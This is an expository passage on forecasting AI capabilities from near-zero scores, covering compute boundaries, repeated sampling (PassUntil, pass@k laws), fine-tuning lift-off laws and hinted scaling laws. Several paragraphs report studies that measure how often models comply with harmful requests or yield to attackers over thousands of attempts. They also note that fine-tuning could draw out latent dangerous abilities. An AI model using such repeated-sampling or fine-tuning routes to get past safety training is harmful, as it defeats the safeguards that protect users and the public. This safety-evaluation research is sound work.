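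Zhang and colleagues also fit the boundary by model size and date. They estimate that, for a 13-billion-parameter model, it rose from 3% to 94% on the hard MATH problems between the start and end of their data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Some of the rise came from extra compute, because developers now train small models on far more text. Llama 2 7B used 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B used 15 trillion, so the newer model took almost nine times the compute to train at nearly the same size.

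But compute does not explain everything. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The boundary that Zhang and colleagues fitted without separating the periods gives only 54% on these problems at 10^24 FLOP, compared with 94% from the fit that takes dates into account. Among leading models with known compute, they found no visible relationship between compute and scores on the hard MATH problems, but a clear one on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

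### What a new training recipe changes

Reasoning training, which rewards a model for working through a problem step by step and reaching the right answer, is a likely cause of the shift in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues' horizontal axis counts only the compute used to pretrain the base model, so a model that gains a new ability through reasoning training moves straight up on a plot like theirs. Their data show that the boundary moved, but do not separate the effect of reasoning training from the effects of better training data and other changes. Zhang and colleagues do find that post-training adds most on MATH and IFEval, the two benchmarks where the boundary moved, and much less on the other four.

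Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, shows a similar effect without any change in training. Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves for GSM8K with and without it. For Llama 2 models, the curves give:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 × 10^21 | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 8.4 × 10^22 | 6% | 17% |
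| 8.4 × 10^23 | 17% | 61% |

The two methods perform almost equally well at the lowest amount of compute, so a forecaster with only models of that size would have had no sign that written reasoning would later help so much. Ruan and colleagues could predict the gain because their fit included models up to 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, where the curves had already separated.

A new recipe can affect a forecast in two ways. The first is to raise all abilities together, so that each unit of compute improves the model more. On the earlier example curve with a slope of 3, a recipe equivalent to ten times the compute would raise a predicted success rate of 1% to 17%. Forecasts based on compute would be wrong, but an observational scaling law could still work, because the new model's scores on easy tasks would rise too.

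If the training recipe improves mathematics far more than common sense or general knowledge, the relationship between the easy benchmarks and the hard task also changes. The weights that Ruan and colleagues estimated from older models may then be wrong, even if the new model's scores on the easy benchmarks are known exactly. They list fine-tuning and using more compute to answer among the cases their study did not cover.

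Forecasters can try to correct for steady gains in training efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and benchmarks on a common scale without assuming any link to compute, and uses that scale to estimate how quickly training is becoming more efficient. Its estimates are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Forecasts based on release date already include these gains, as long as the pace stays the same. An entirely new training recipe is harder to correct for. Zhang and colleagues expect a new recipe to become apparent when too many new models exceed the old boundary, and recommend fitting a new boundary at that point. By then, some of those models may already have succeeded at tasks that the old boundary implied they would fail.

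## Repeated sampling to measure very small success rates

Forecasters need some successes to fit a curve, but weak models rarely succeed in the few attempts that most benchmarks allow. Testers can sometimes record successes by having a weak model try the same task many thousands of times. If one model succeeds once in 50,000 attempts and a larger one once in 2,000, the forecaster can see a trend, whereas an ordinary test would score both models at zero.

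### PassUntil

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, call their version of this method PassUntil. A program checks each answer as the model produces it and stops after r correct answers. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success probability is

p ≈ r / K

Hu and colleagues sampled until they had r successes, with r set to 1 or 2, and on most tests they stopped after 100,000 attempts if they hadn't reached r. Getting r successes takes r/p attempts on average, where p is the success rate per attempt, so hard tasks need far more attempts than easy ones.

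If the true success probability is 1 in 100,000, a tester who waits for one success needs 100,000 attempts on average. In 90% of cases, the first success comes between attempt 5,000 and attempt 300,000, so the estimated rate falls between a third of the true rate and almost 20 times that rate. A tester who stops after 100,000 attempts has a 37% chance of seeing no successes.

The estimate from a single success is also too high on average, because a lucky early success gives a very large value. Over many repetitions, 1/K averages about 11.5 times the true rate. Waiting for a second success doubles the expected number of attempts, and the resulting estimate, 2/K, averages about twice the true rate. The standard correction, (r − 1)/(K − 1), where r is the number of successes, removes the bias but leaves most of the scatter. To measure this rate to within about 10%, the tester would need around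 100 successes, which would take about ten million attempts.

### A forecast from rates near zero

Hu and colleagues also derive a law for how the success probability should grow with model size. They assume that the loss on each token of the correct answer falls as a power of the number of parameters N. Multiplying the token probabilities together then gives

p = e^(−cN^(−α))

where c and α are constants for the task. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's pass rate has the same form, with compute in place of N. Taking logarithms twice turns the curve into a straight line, ln(−ln p) = ln c − α ln N.

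For example, if a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and a model ten times larger succeeds once in 1,000, then −ln p falls from 11.5 to 6.9, which multiplies it by 0.6. At the same rate, two more tenfold increases in size would reduce it to 4.1 and then 2.5, for success rates of 1.6% and 8.3%. With only 100 attempts each, the first two models would probably both have scored zero.

To test the law, Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and text. They predicted the success rates of the largest model in each series from the six smaller ones, first with one curve for the whole test and then with a separate curve for each problem:

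| Test and training data | Measured | One curve | Curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval (mixture) | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding (mixture) | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie (mixture) | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's best-known result is the first forecast, which was off by 0.05% of the measured value. The other three forecasts made with a curve per problem were off by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%. The first forecast was probably so close partly by luck, because sampling noise alone would move the measured rate by more than the forecast's error of 0.003 percentage points.

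Fitting a separate curve for each problem helps on HumanEval because its programming problems vary widely in difficulty. On one easy problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters. On a hard one, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the rate then rose from 0.06% to 0.8%. When a problem had too few successes to fit a curve, Hu and colleagues predicted the larger model's loss on a reference answer and converted it to a success rate, using the relationship between loss and success rate on easier problems.

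The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to first success, since an ordinary test with one attempt per question would usually give zero at those rates. But the forecasts didn't extrapolate far, because the largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.5 times as much training compute.

### Tasks that improved faster than the law

The law failed on another group of eight tasks, in which the model must infer an odd rule from four examples, such as an unusual way of writing dates. On five of them, the success rate grew faster with size than the law allows, so someone who extended the early trend would have expected success only at a larger model size than was needed. On the other three, one or both of the two smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts, so Hu and colleagues could not classify the curves reliably.

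Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain two mechanisms for solving a task, and that growth accelerates when the faster-improving one takes over. A curve based on this idea fits the five tasks better, but it also has more constants to adjust, and they describe their own test of the idea as superficial. They fitted these curves after measuring all the models and did not use them to make forecasts. They also show that needing many steps does not explain the acceleration. They prove that if every step of a task follows the law independently, growth on the whole task slows relative to the law, because the slowest-improving step increasingly determines the success rate.

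PassUntil is an early result from small models, and later work has tested parts of it on a larger scale. Krajewski and colleagues' law has the same form and worked for larger models, but only when they scored above chance, whereas PassUntil is meant for models that still score close to zero. Most later research on massive sampling instead measures how much one model gains from more attempts.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

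In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, which is far smaller, went from 0.27% to 57% on competition mathematics. On SWE-bench Lite, where an agent has to fix real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

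Brown and colleagues plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k and found that models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. A larger model needed only a few attempts to match what a smaller one achieved with many. A forecaster who could predict the size of the shift could use repeated-sampling data from existing models to help predict the next model's results, but Brown and colleagues only compared models they had already tested. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) later derived how pass@k depends on training in a linear model that can be solved exactly but is much simpler than a language model.

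Brown and colleagues also found that the negative logarithm of the average pass@k often falls roughly as a power of k. When most tasks are solved, this quantity is close to the share of tasks still unsolved. The result is surprising because the chance of failing one task k times, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially, faster than any power law.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that single tasks do follow the exponential. The average behaves differently because tasks have different success probabilities, an explanation that *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had also proposed. Suppose the probabilities on a benchmark are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, which works out to

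1 / (k + 1)

After one attempt, half the mixed tasks are unsolved, the same as if every task had a 50% chance of success. After nine attempts, 10% are unsolved, compared with 0.2% if every task had a 50% chance. After 999 attempts, 0.1% are unsolved, and these typically have success probabilities of around one in a thousand or less. The few hardest tasks therefore determine the shape of the curve at large k.

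Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version of this. The curve falls as k^(−b) if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), and under mild conditions the converse also holds. A small b means that many tasks have tiny success probabilities. If b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the unsolved share. One model they studied, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law when attackers tried to get past its safety training. The attackers succeeded with every prompt within the attempts allowed, so no group of very hard prompts slowed the curve's fall.

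### Tasks that no attempt has solved

A power law up to 10,000 attempts does not show that every remaining task is solvable. Suppose one task in a thousand in the evenly spread example is impossible. After 99 attempts, 1.1% of tasks are unsolved instead of 1.0%, a difference too small to detect on most benchmarks. After 9,999 attempts, 0.11% are unsolved instead of 0.01%, and more attempts will barely lower that figure. In an extreme case, Brown and colleagues found that all eight Pythia models failed every competitive programming problem in 10,000 attempts, possibly because their training data contained less code.

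Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tried to predict pass@k at up to 1,000 attempts from far fewer attempts. Extending a straight line on logarithmic axes often gave pass rates above 100%, and an earlier method from Schaeffer and colleagues gave rates that were too low at large k. Their own method fits a beta distribution to the success probabilities across tasks and directs each new attempt to a task with the fewest successes so far. Its predictions came closest to the results measured from 10,000 attempts per task.

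The beta distribution, however, assumes that every task has a success probability above zero, and 10,000 attempts are too few to check rates below about 1 in 10,000. The method can predict what share of a benchmark a model will solve, but its estimate for a task with no successes depends mostly on the other tasks and the assumed shape of the distribution.

A few failed runs reveal little about whether a small coding agent can ever solve a task. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, tested an agent built on Google's Gemma 4 E4B on 128 software tasks. It failed 83 of them in all eight runs. Two modified versions of the agent then made eight more runs between them on each of those 83 tasks. Ten of these 664 runs succeeded, solving seven different tasks. The other 76 tasks remained unsolved after all 16 runs.

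Nguyen does not credit the modifications for the seven newly solved tasks, because an unchanged agent might also have produced a few late successes. A task that the original agent solves one time in ten has a 43% chance of going unsolved in eight runs.

### Forecasting rare outputs

A company that tests a model on 1,000 queries may later receive millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely the worst of those later queries is to produce a harmful output. They measure the probability of such an output for each test query, including queries whose actual answers were all harmless. They then use the ten highest probabilities to extrapolate how the maximum grows with the number of queries.

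The extrapolation assumes that −ln p for the worst query falls as a power of the number of queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, and each further tenfold increase in queries also multiplies it by two thirds. That gives 6.1 for 10,000 queries and 4.1 for 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. The task scaling law of Hu and colleagues uses the same arithmetic, with the number of parameters in place of the number of queries.

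Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability of an undesired output among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In their main tests, which covered requests for dangerous information, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, an average error of 1.7 implies that the rest missed by more than a thousandfold on average. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

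Most of these tests tracked the probability of one specific harmful text, which can be calculated without sampling. In a smaller test that sampled full answers, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

These forecasts extrapolate to more attempts by the same model, with later queries drawn from the same source as the test queries. The method can predict that a model that produces nothing harmful in a thousand queries will do so within a hundred thousand, but it cannot predict what the model's successor will be able to do.

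Measuring very small probabilities can take many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, and complied at least once with 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. To reduce the number of samples, they use importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the altered one.

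For example, suppose the original model produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered one once in ten. In 500 attempts, the original has a 5% chance of producing any. The altered model produces about 50, and if each receives a weight of 1/1,000, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. In the experiments, this approach matched brute-force sampling with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many samples. It requires access to the model's parameters and relies on an AI judge that can make mistakes. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering.

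Importance sampling is harder to use for predicting first success at a task than for measuring rare harmful answers. A model that usually refuses a harmful request may already have the knowledge to answer it, so a small change can make harmful answers common. If a model fails because a task is too difficult, the tester would need an altered version of the model that often succeeds, and building one may be as hard as solving the task.

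### Where sampling stops working

Marking 100,000 answers by hand is impractical, so all these methods need an automatic checker. Software tests and proof checkers work well, but even rare mistakes matter at this scale. If a checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in 10,000, a model that cannot do the task has a 63% chance of at least one false success in 10,000 attempts.

A user without an answer key also has to recognise the one good answer among thousands. Brown and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B produced a correct answer to 82.9% of mathematics problems within 100 attempts and 98.4% within 10,000. Over the same range, the success rate of common methods for choosing a final answer rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4%. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap with 20 newer model configurations. Their median pass@k rose from 56% to 82% between 1 and 80 attempts, but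 one method of choosing the answer did worse with 80 candidates than with one. The difficulty of recognising a correct answer gives limited protection against misuse, because an attacker can often see whether an attack has worked.

Lucky guesses can also distort these measurements. Hu and colleagues removed 9 of 50 questions from Emoji Movie, a test of naming films from emoji, because the titles were common words that a model could produce by accident. Small and large models got these right about equally often, which is a sign of guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, leaves multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results for this reason.

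Repeated sampling quickly becomes too slow and expensive for long agent tasks. Nguyen's workstation completes about 250 runs per hour, so 100,000 runs of one task would take 400 hours, and 100,000 runs of each of the 76 unsolved tasks would take about three and a half years. Brown and colleagues give a 2024 price of $0.17 per attempt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so 100,000 attempts at one software bug would cost $17,000.

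Some tasks have success rates too low to measure by repeated sampling on any realistic budget. A model with a 10% chance of completing each of ten independent steps will complete the whole task about once in ten billion attempts. A tester who stops after 100,000 failures has only an upper bound on the success rate, and that bound is hundreds of thousands of times the true rate. Hints that supply part of the solution can produce successes in far fewer attempts, but the forecaster must then work out what the success rate with hints implies about the rate without them.

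## Fine-tuning and hints: lifting weak models off the floor

A forecaster can give a weak model hints or train it further on the task, and either can raise its score above the floor.

### Moving the lift-off point with fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues made the first direct attempt to predict a lift-off point from models that all score at chance. In their hinge-shaped formula, the score stays at the floor until the pretraining loss drops to the lift-off point E, then rises in a straight line. The straight line describes the rise only crudely, but it gives E an exact value, and they try to predict only E.

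Their experiments used checkpoints of the 3-, 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's original Llama models. After fine-tuning on a task, the checkpoints' scores followed the same hinge shape but left the floor at a higher loss, so weaker models could succeed. At any given loss, the gain was about the same for all three sizes. When the researchers fine-tuned the smallest model on random samples of the training data, its scores left the floor at a higher loss with larger samples.

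They describe this movement with a second formula, which they call an emergence law:

E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants for the task. To predict the lift-off point of models without fine-tuning, they set D to the number of worked examples in an ordinary test prompt, which is five for MMLU. This treats reading five examples as equivalent to training on five. Values of D from one to a few times the usual number gave similar accuracy.

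Suppose k = 0.005, α = 2 and C = 1.80, with natural logarithms. Lift-off then comes at a loss of 2.22 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, 2.07 after 1,500 and 1.98 after 400. A forecaster whose best model has a loss of 1.95 can observe all three lift-offs. With five examples, lift-off comes at a loss of 1.81, which that model hasn't reached.

The last step is a long extrapolation. A different curve, with α = 1, can pass through the same points at 400 and 10,000 examples and differ by only about 0.01 at 1,500, yet put lift-off without fine-tuning at 1.65 instead of 1.81. The most useful results therefore come from the smallest data sets that still produce a visible lift-off, often a few hundred examples. Snell and colleagues gave small data sets more weight.

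They could not observe E directly, so they put E(D) into the hinge formula and fitted all the constants to all the scores at once. They also let the floor rise slightly with fine-tuning, because a model can pick up superficial patterns from the training data. On GSM8K, for example, always giving the most common answer in the training data scores 2.6%.

### Forecasts on four benchmarks

Snell and colleagues fitted the law only to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and used the two larger models to find the true lift-off points. Besides MMLU, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, they used CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if an English sentence is grammatical.

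| Benchmark | Forecast lift-off (loss) | Actual lift-off (loss) | Reach (multiple of compute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 |

To measure how far ahead the method could forecast, they removed the most advanced checkpoints and refitted the law. They then took the weakest set of checkpoints that still gave a successful forecast, and compared its strongest member's compute with that of the first model past lift-off. They report a reach of up to four times the compute "in some cases". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, published in November 2026, still gives this figure for the method. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 reached a thousand times the compute, but only for problems that smaller models could already solve.

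A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) of the true point. For comparison, the 13- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 had losses of 1.675 and 1.575 after training on the same amount of text. This 0.1-nat difference corresponds to 2.6 times the compute, which is further ahead than the method could forecast on CoLA and CommonsenseQA. The errors in the table are smaller, at most 0.064 nats.

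The law's largest error was on CoLA. The forecast loss was too low, so models began to succeed earlier in training than predicted. This is more dangerous than the error on MMLU, where they began to succeed later than predicted.

Snell and colleagues also calculated 90% ranges for the lift-off points. The true points for MMLU and CoLA fell outside these ranges, although four benchmarks are too few to judge the ranges properly. The calculation was unstable until they adjusted a setting that also affects the width of the ranges, so the widths do not depend on the data alone.

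Small changes to the data could ruin a forecast. For each amount of fine-tuning data, the researchers drew two random samples. With only the second sample, all four forecasts were within 0.1 nats. With only the first, the error was 0.24 on MMLU and 1.56 on CommonsenseQA, the latter far too large to be useful. When they removed the latest one to four checkpoints, only 6 of the 16 forecasts were within 0.1 nats. On GSM8K, the forecast failed with three checkpoints removed but succeeded with four, so even a success at long range may be partly luck.

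Three of the GSM8K checkpoints used in the main fit were technically already past the lift-off point. They scored below 3%, and nobody could have known they were past it without the larger models. The forecast stayed within 0.1 nats when the researchers left out the last two or last four checkpoints.

Their most ambitious forecast was for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models solved 0.04% of them, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. Fine-tuning again shifted the lift-off point into the range of existing models, and the law predicted that models without fine-tuning would lift off at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of the largest model. If the Llama 2 trend holds, a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach that loss, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. A second way of estimating the uncertainty gave a range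 of 225 to 830 billion. Testing the forecast would require a model of that size trained on the same data.

### What fine-tuning requires

The method needs a model whose weights the forecaster can change, so an outside forecaster who can only send prompts can't use it. Snell and colleagues found that adding or removing examples in the prompt didn't move the lift-off point on MMLU. Neither did prefix tuning, which trains a short artificial prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A very small update to the weights moved the point about as far as full fine-tuning.

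Fine-tuning also needs training data for the task. MMLU has no proper training set, so the researchers trained on its test questions and tested on a separate set. For a task such as breaking into a company network, collecting even a few hundred good examples could be difficult and risky. The method also requires many runs. The MMLU forecast used 78 fine-tuned models and the CoLA forecast used 189, not counting the search for good training settings.

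The third requirement is a pretraining loss that is comparable across models. Snell and colleagues worried that the law might not hold for different architectures. Later research, which Lourie and colleagues rely on in their 2026 paper, found that models with the same loss have the same abilities, even with different architectures and tokenizers, provided that they were pretrained on the same data. When the data differ, the forecaster needs to measure every model's loss on the same text and fit the law separately for each set of pretraining data. Snell and colleagues did this for two generations of OpenLLaMA trained on different text, measuring the loss of both on C4. They correctly predicted that the second generation would begin to improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the first.

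Lower pretraining loss does not always make a model better after fine-tuning, however. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that pretraining OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion improved the model itself but lowered its scores after fine-tuning by 2% or more on several benchmarks. The longer pretraining had made the model's abilities easier to damage. If this happens in a forecaster's strongest checkpoints, their fine-tuned scores will make the lift-off point look further away than it is.

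The problem probably did not affect the OpenLLaMA forecasts. The decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500 training tokens per parameter, whereas the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model had only about 330. Springer and colleagues also saw no decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But developers now train some small models for much longer, such as Llama 3 8B, which had nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

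Each OpenLLaMA forecast used checkpoints from a single training run, so those checkpoints can't show the differences between runs that Baherwani and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues found.

Nobody knows why fine-tuning moves the lift-off point. It may bring out an ability the model already has, or it may speed up a change that further pretraining would eventually have produced. If the ability is already there, an attacker with access to the weights could bring it out, so the fine-tuned score would be a better measure of the danger than the ordinary one. Snell and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning on one task would work as well for agents, which must combine many skills.

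### Hints that make the test easier

*Hinted Scaling Laws*, by Suze van Adrichem, Luke Bailey and colleagues at Stanford, leaves the model unchanged and helps it during the test. A hint level H controls the amount of help, and H = 0 is the original benchmark. The researchers tried three methods.

In *truncation*, the model reads the first part of a worked solution before it answers. At H = 0.3, it sees the first 30%. In *masking*, it sees the whole solution with random words blanked out, and H is the share of words left visible. For both methods, the researchers removed the final answer so that the model could not copy it.

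*Logit mixing* uses a stronger model, the teacher, to influence each token the tested model writes. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities. Logit mixing adds H times the teacher's logits to the tested model's logits. H can be larger than 1, and when it is very large, the teacher in effect writes the answer alone.

Scores rose smoothly with the hint level, even for models that scored near zero without hints. On GSM8K, models from the Delphi ladder scored near zero without hints until about 10^22 FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model with at least 9 × 10^18 FLOP scored above 7%.

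Van Adrichem and colleagues then fitted one formula to all the models and hint levels together:

score = max(F, b + (a − b) / (1 + e^(−z)))

z = β₁x + β₂H + β₃

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, or of the number of parameters for families without a proper ladder. F is the floor, and a and b are the upper and lower ends of the sigmoid. The constant β₁ is the effect of a tenfold increase in scale, β₂ is the effect of raising the hint level by 1, and β₃ sets the curve's position. To forecast a larger model's ordinary score, they put its scale into the formula and set H to zero.

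The ratio β₂/β₁ is the number of tenfold increases in compute that would have the same effect as raising help (H) from 0 to 1. If β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 8, that number is four.

### An example of a hinted forecast

Suppose these are the true constants, β₃ is −47, and scores can run from 0% to 100%. Three small models would then have the following success rates:

| Hint level | 10^18 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP |
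|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| 0.5 | 0.09% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 27% | 73% |

A test with a few hundred questions would usually give three zeros in the first row, so the forecaster would have no curve to extend. The last row has a clear trend. Its scores on the logit scale are −3, −1 and 1, so each tenfold increase in compute adds 2. In the last column, raising the hint level from 0.5 to 1 raises the logit from −3 to 1, so the logit rises by 8 per unit of hint.

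Removing the whole hint from the 10^20 model therefore lowers its logit from 1 to −7, a success rate of 0.09%. A model with 10^23 FLOP has three more tenfold increases in compute, which add 6 to the logit, so its forecast without a hint is a logit of −1, or 27%. The 10^19 model has the same success rate with a full hint, because the hint raises the logit as much as four tenfold increases in compute.

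### How accurate the forecasts were

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the method on Delphi and on four families of finished models, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3. Besides GSM8K, they used AIME, an American mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. They fitted the formula to a family's smallest models and used it to forecast the scores of the largest. The median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a sigmoid fitted to the same models' scores without hints.

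Hints improved the forecast most on AIME when it was fitted to only two small Qwen2.5 models. Their ordinary scores were so low that they barely constrained the sigmoid's shape, and it predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%, an error of 88 points. With hints, the average of the masking and truncation forecasts was off by 3 points. The hinted forecast for the largest model was closer in 17 of 19 such comparisons.

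On Delphi, logit mixing gave the best results. It forecast the largest model's GSM8K score to within 3 points, using models with at most a thousandth of that model's compute.

The researchers also tried the two-step method. When they fitted it only to small Delphi models, it predicted scores near zero for every larger one and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points. Adding eleven outside models that already did well on GSM8K fixed the second step, but small errors in the predicted loss still led to large errors in the predicted score.

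The Delphi forecasts depended on repeated training runs at the same amount of compute. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained additional models so that they had three, with different random seeds, at every amount of compute below 10^23 FLOP, and fitted the formula to the average scores. Over nine sets of training models, from the smallest few to nearly the whole ladder, the mean error was 3.3 points with three seeds and 10.2 with one. Most developers have only a single ladder, so their forecasts may have about three times as much error.

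The best Delphi result also relied on a teacher that could already do the task, Llama 3.1 8B. This teacher had the full solution in its prompt and took several times as much compute to train as the largest Delphi model. Someone forecasting when any model will first succeed would have no such teacher. When the researchers used a Delphi model as the teacher instead, its answers were often unnatural and sometimes mentioned the hint. They judged the resulting forecasts to be poor.

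### Whether help trades for scale at a constant rate

Every forecast that uses hints assumes that the exchange rate measured with hints still applies when the remaining hint is removed. In the worked example, the forecaster measured an effect of 4 logits from moving from half a hint to a full one, and assumed that moving from no hint to half a hint would have the same effect.

If the first half of the hint is worth only 2 logits, the 10^20 model has an unhinted logit of −5 rather than −7, and the 10^23 model will score 73% rather than 27%. If the first half is worth 6 logits, the 10^23 model will score 5%. All three cases fit the scores at hint levels 0.5 and 1 perfectly.

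Repeated sampling without hints could help distinguish them. The 10^20 model would succeed without hints 0.7%, 0.09% or 0.01% of the time. In 16,000 attempts, that would give about 110, 15 or 2 successes, which are easy to tell apart. But this only works if lucky guesses are rarer than real solutions. The Delphi models below 10^22 FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K without hints, and the fitted floor was 2.5%, close to what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. Successes at these rates could easily be guesses, so they are weak evidence about the exchange rate near zero help.

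The measured exchange rates were only roughly constant. Van Adrichem and colleagues drew lines connecting the combinations of scale and hint level that gave the same score. These lines would be straight and parallel if the exchange rate were constant, and they nearly were for Qwen3.5 on Humanity's Last Exam. For Delphi on GSM8K, the largest deviations came near the floor, the region that matters most for predicting first success. With masking, the lines flattened among the smaller models, so a bigger model needed almost as much help as a smaller one to reach the same low score.

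Because of these deviations, Delphi forecasts from masking were much too low and those from truncation much too high when the target had more than ten times the compute of the largest model in the fit. Their average was accurate because the errors cancelled, but they might not cancel on another task. A forecaster who had used only masking to predict a dangerous ability would have expected success too late.

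Another problem with truncation is that weak models can't make much use of a solution they are shown. Delphi models below 10^22 FLOP scored at most 12% when shown the entire solution except the final answer. Their hinted scores partly measure how well they read a solution, which may improve at a different rate from the ability to find one.

Logit mixing came closest to a constant rate on Delphi, where the lines of equal score were almost straight and parallel. But on Qwen2.5, small models did better than large ones at intermediate hint levels. The small models' next-word predictions were less confident, so the same hint level gave the teacher more influence over them. When the two models had different most likely tokens at H = 1, the teacher's token ranked first after mixing 51% of the time with the smallest model and 37% with the 7-billion-parameter one. Rescaling the teacher's scores largely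 removed the problem, but the researchers chose this correction after seeing the problem.

They also tested whether hints preserve the order of models that all score close to zero. They chose seven models that solved between 0.06% and 0.81% of AIME problems, and ranked them using 4,096 attempts per problem. One attempt per problem with truncation hints recovered this order about as well as five attempts without hints. Masking did no better on AIME than a single attempt without hints, because some model families gained more from the hints than others. An exchange rate measured on one family may therefore be wrong for another.

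Some kinds of help give no information about how close a model is to succeeding. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues considered a test that gives the model the right answer with probability H. Every model that never succeeds without help then scores exactly H. They prove that a hint can't improve any forecast if its effect depends only on the model's unhinted score. A useful hint has to produce different results for two models that both score zero without it.

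A forecaster can also vary how much help a model gets by allowing more attempts, as Hu and colleagues did with PassUntil. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried pass@k in their formula, counting each doubling of k as one step in the hint level. This approach generally improved on the forecast without hints but did worse than the average of masking and truncation.

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, which uses hints to train models on problems they can't yet solve, measures how strongly a correct answer depends on the hint. It derives that success with a hint carries over better to the problem without the hint when this dependence is low. A forecaster should therefore trust scores with a light hint more than scores with a heavy one, but the weakest models may succeed only with a heavy hint.

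### Tasks without a known solution

Truncation and masking require a correct solution to every problem. GSM8K comes with solutions, but the researchers had to generate them for the other two benchmarks, using leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They used 176 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, selected partly because a model could generate a correct solution to each. Other models had therefore already solved these questions, though they were hard for the small models in the study.

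Hints could help to forecast the first success by any model only on tasks that people already know how to do. For ProgramBench, a tester could reveal part of the source code of the original, human-written programs. For a simulated attack on a company network, a human expert could write out the steps. An open mathematical problem has no known solution to reveal.

The study also left out families in which every model scored zero on the original benchmark, so it did not test whether the method can correctly predict that a larger model will also fail. Delphi was the only family whose models all shared one training recipe, so differences between the models in the other families may account for some of the errors.

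Van Adrichem and colleagues tested only questions that a model answers in a single response. For agent tasks, they suggest replaying part of a successful run and letting the model continue from there. This could also save money, since they estimate that one attempt at AISI's simulated network attack costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model.

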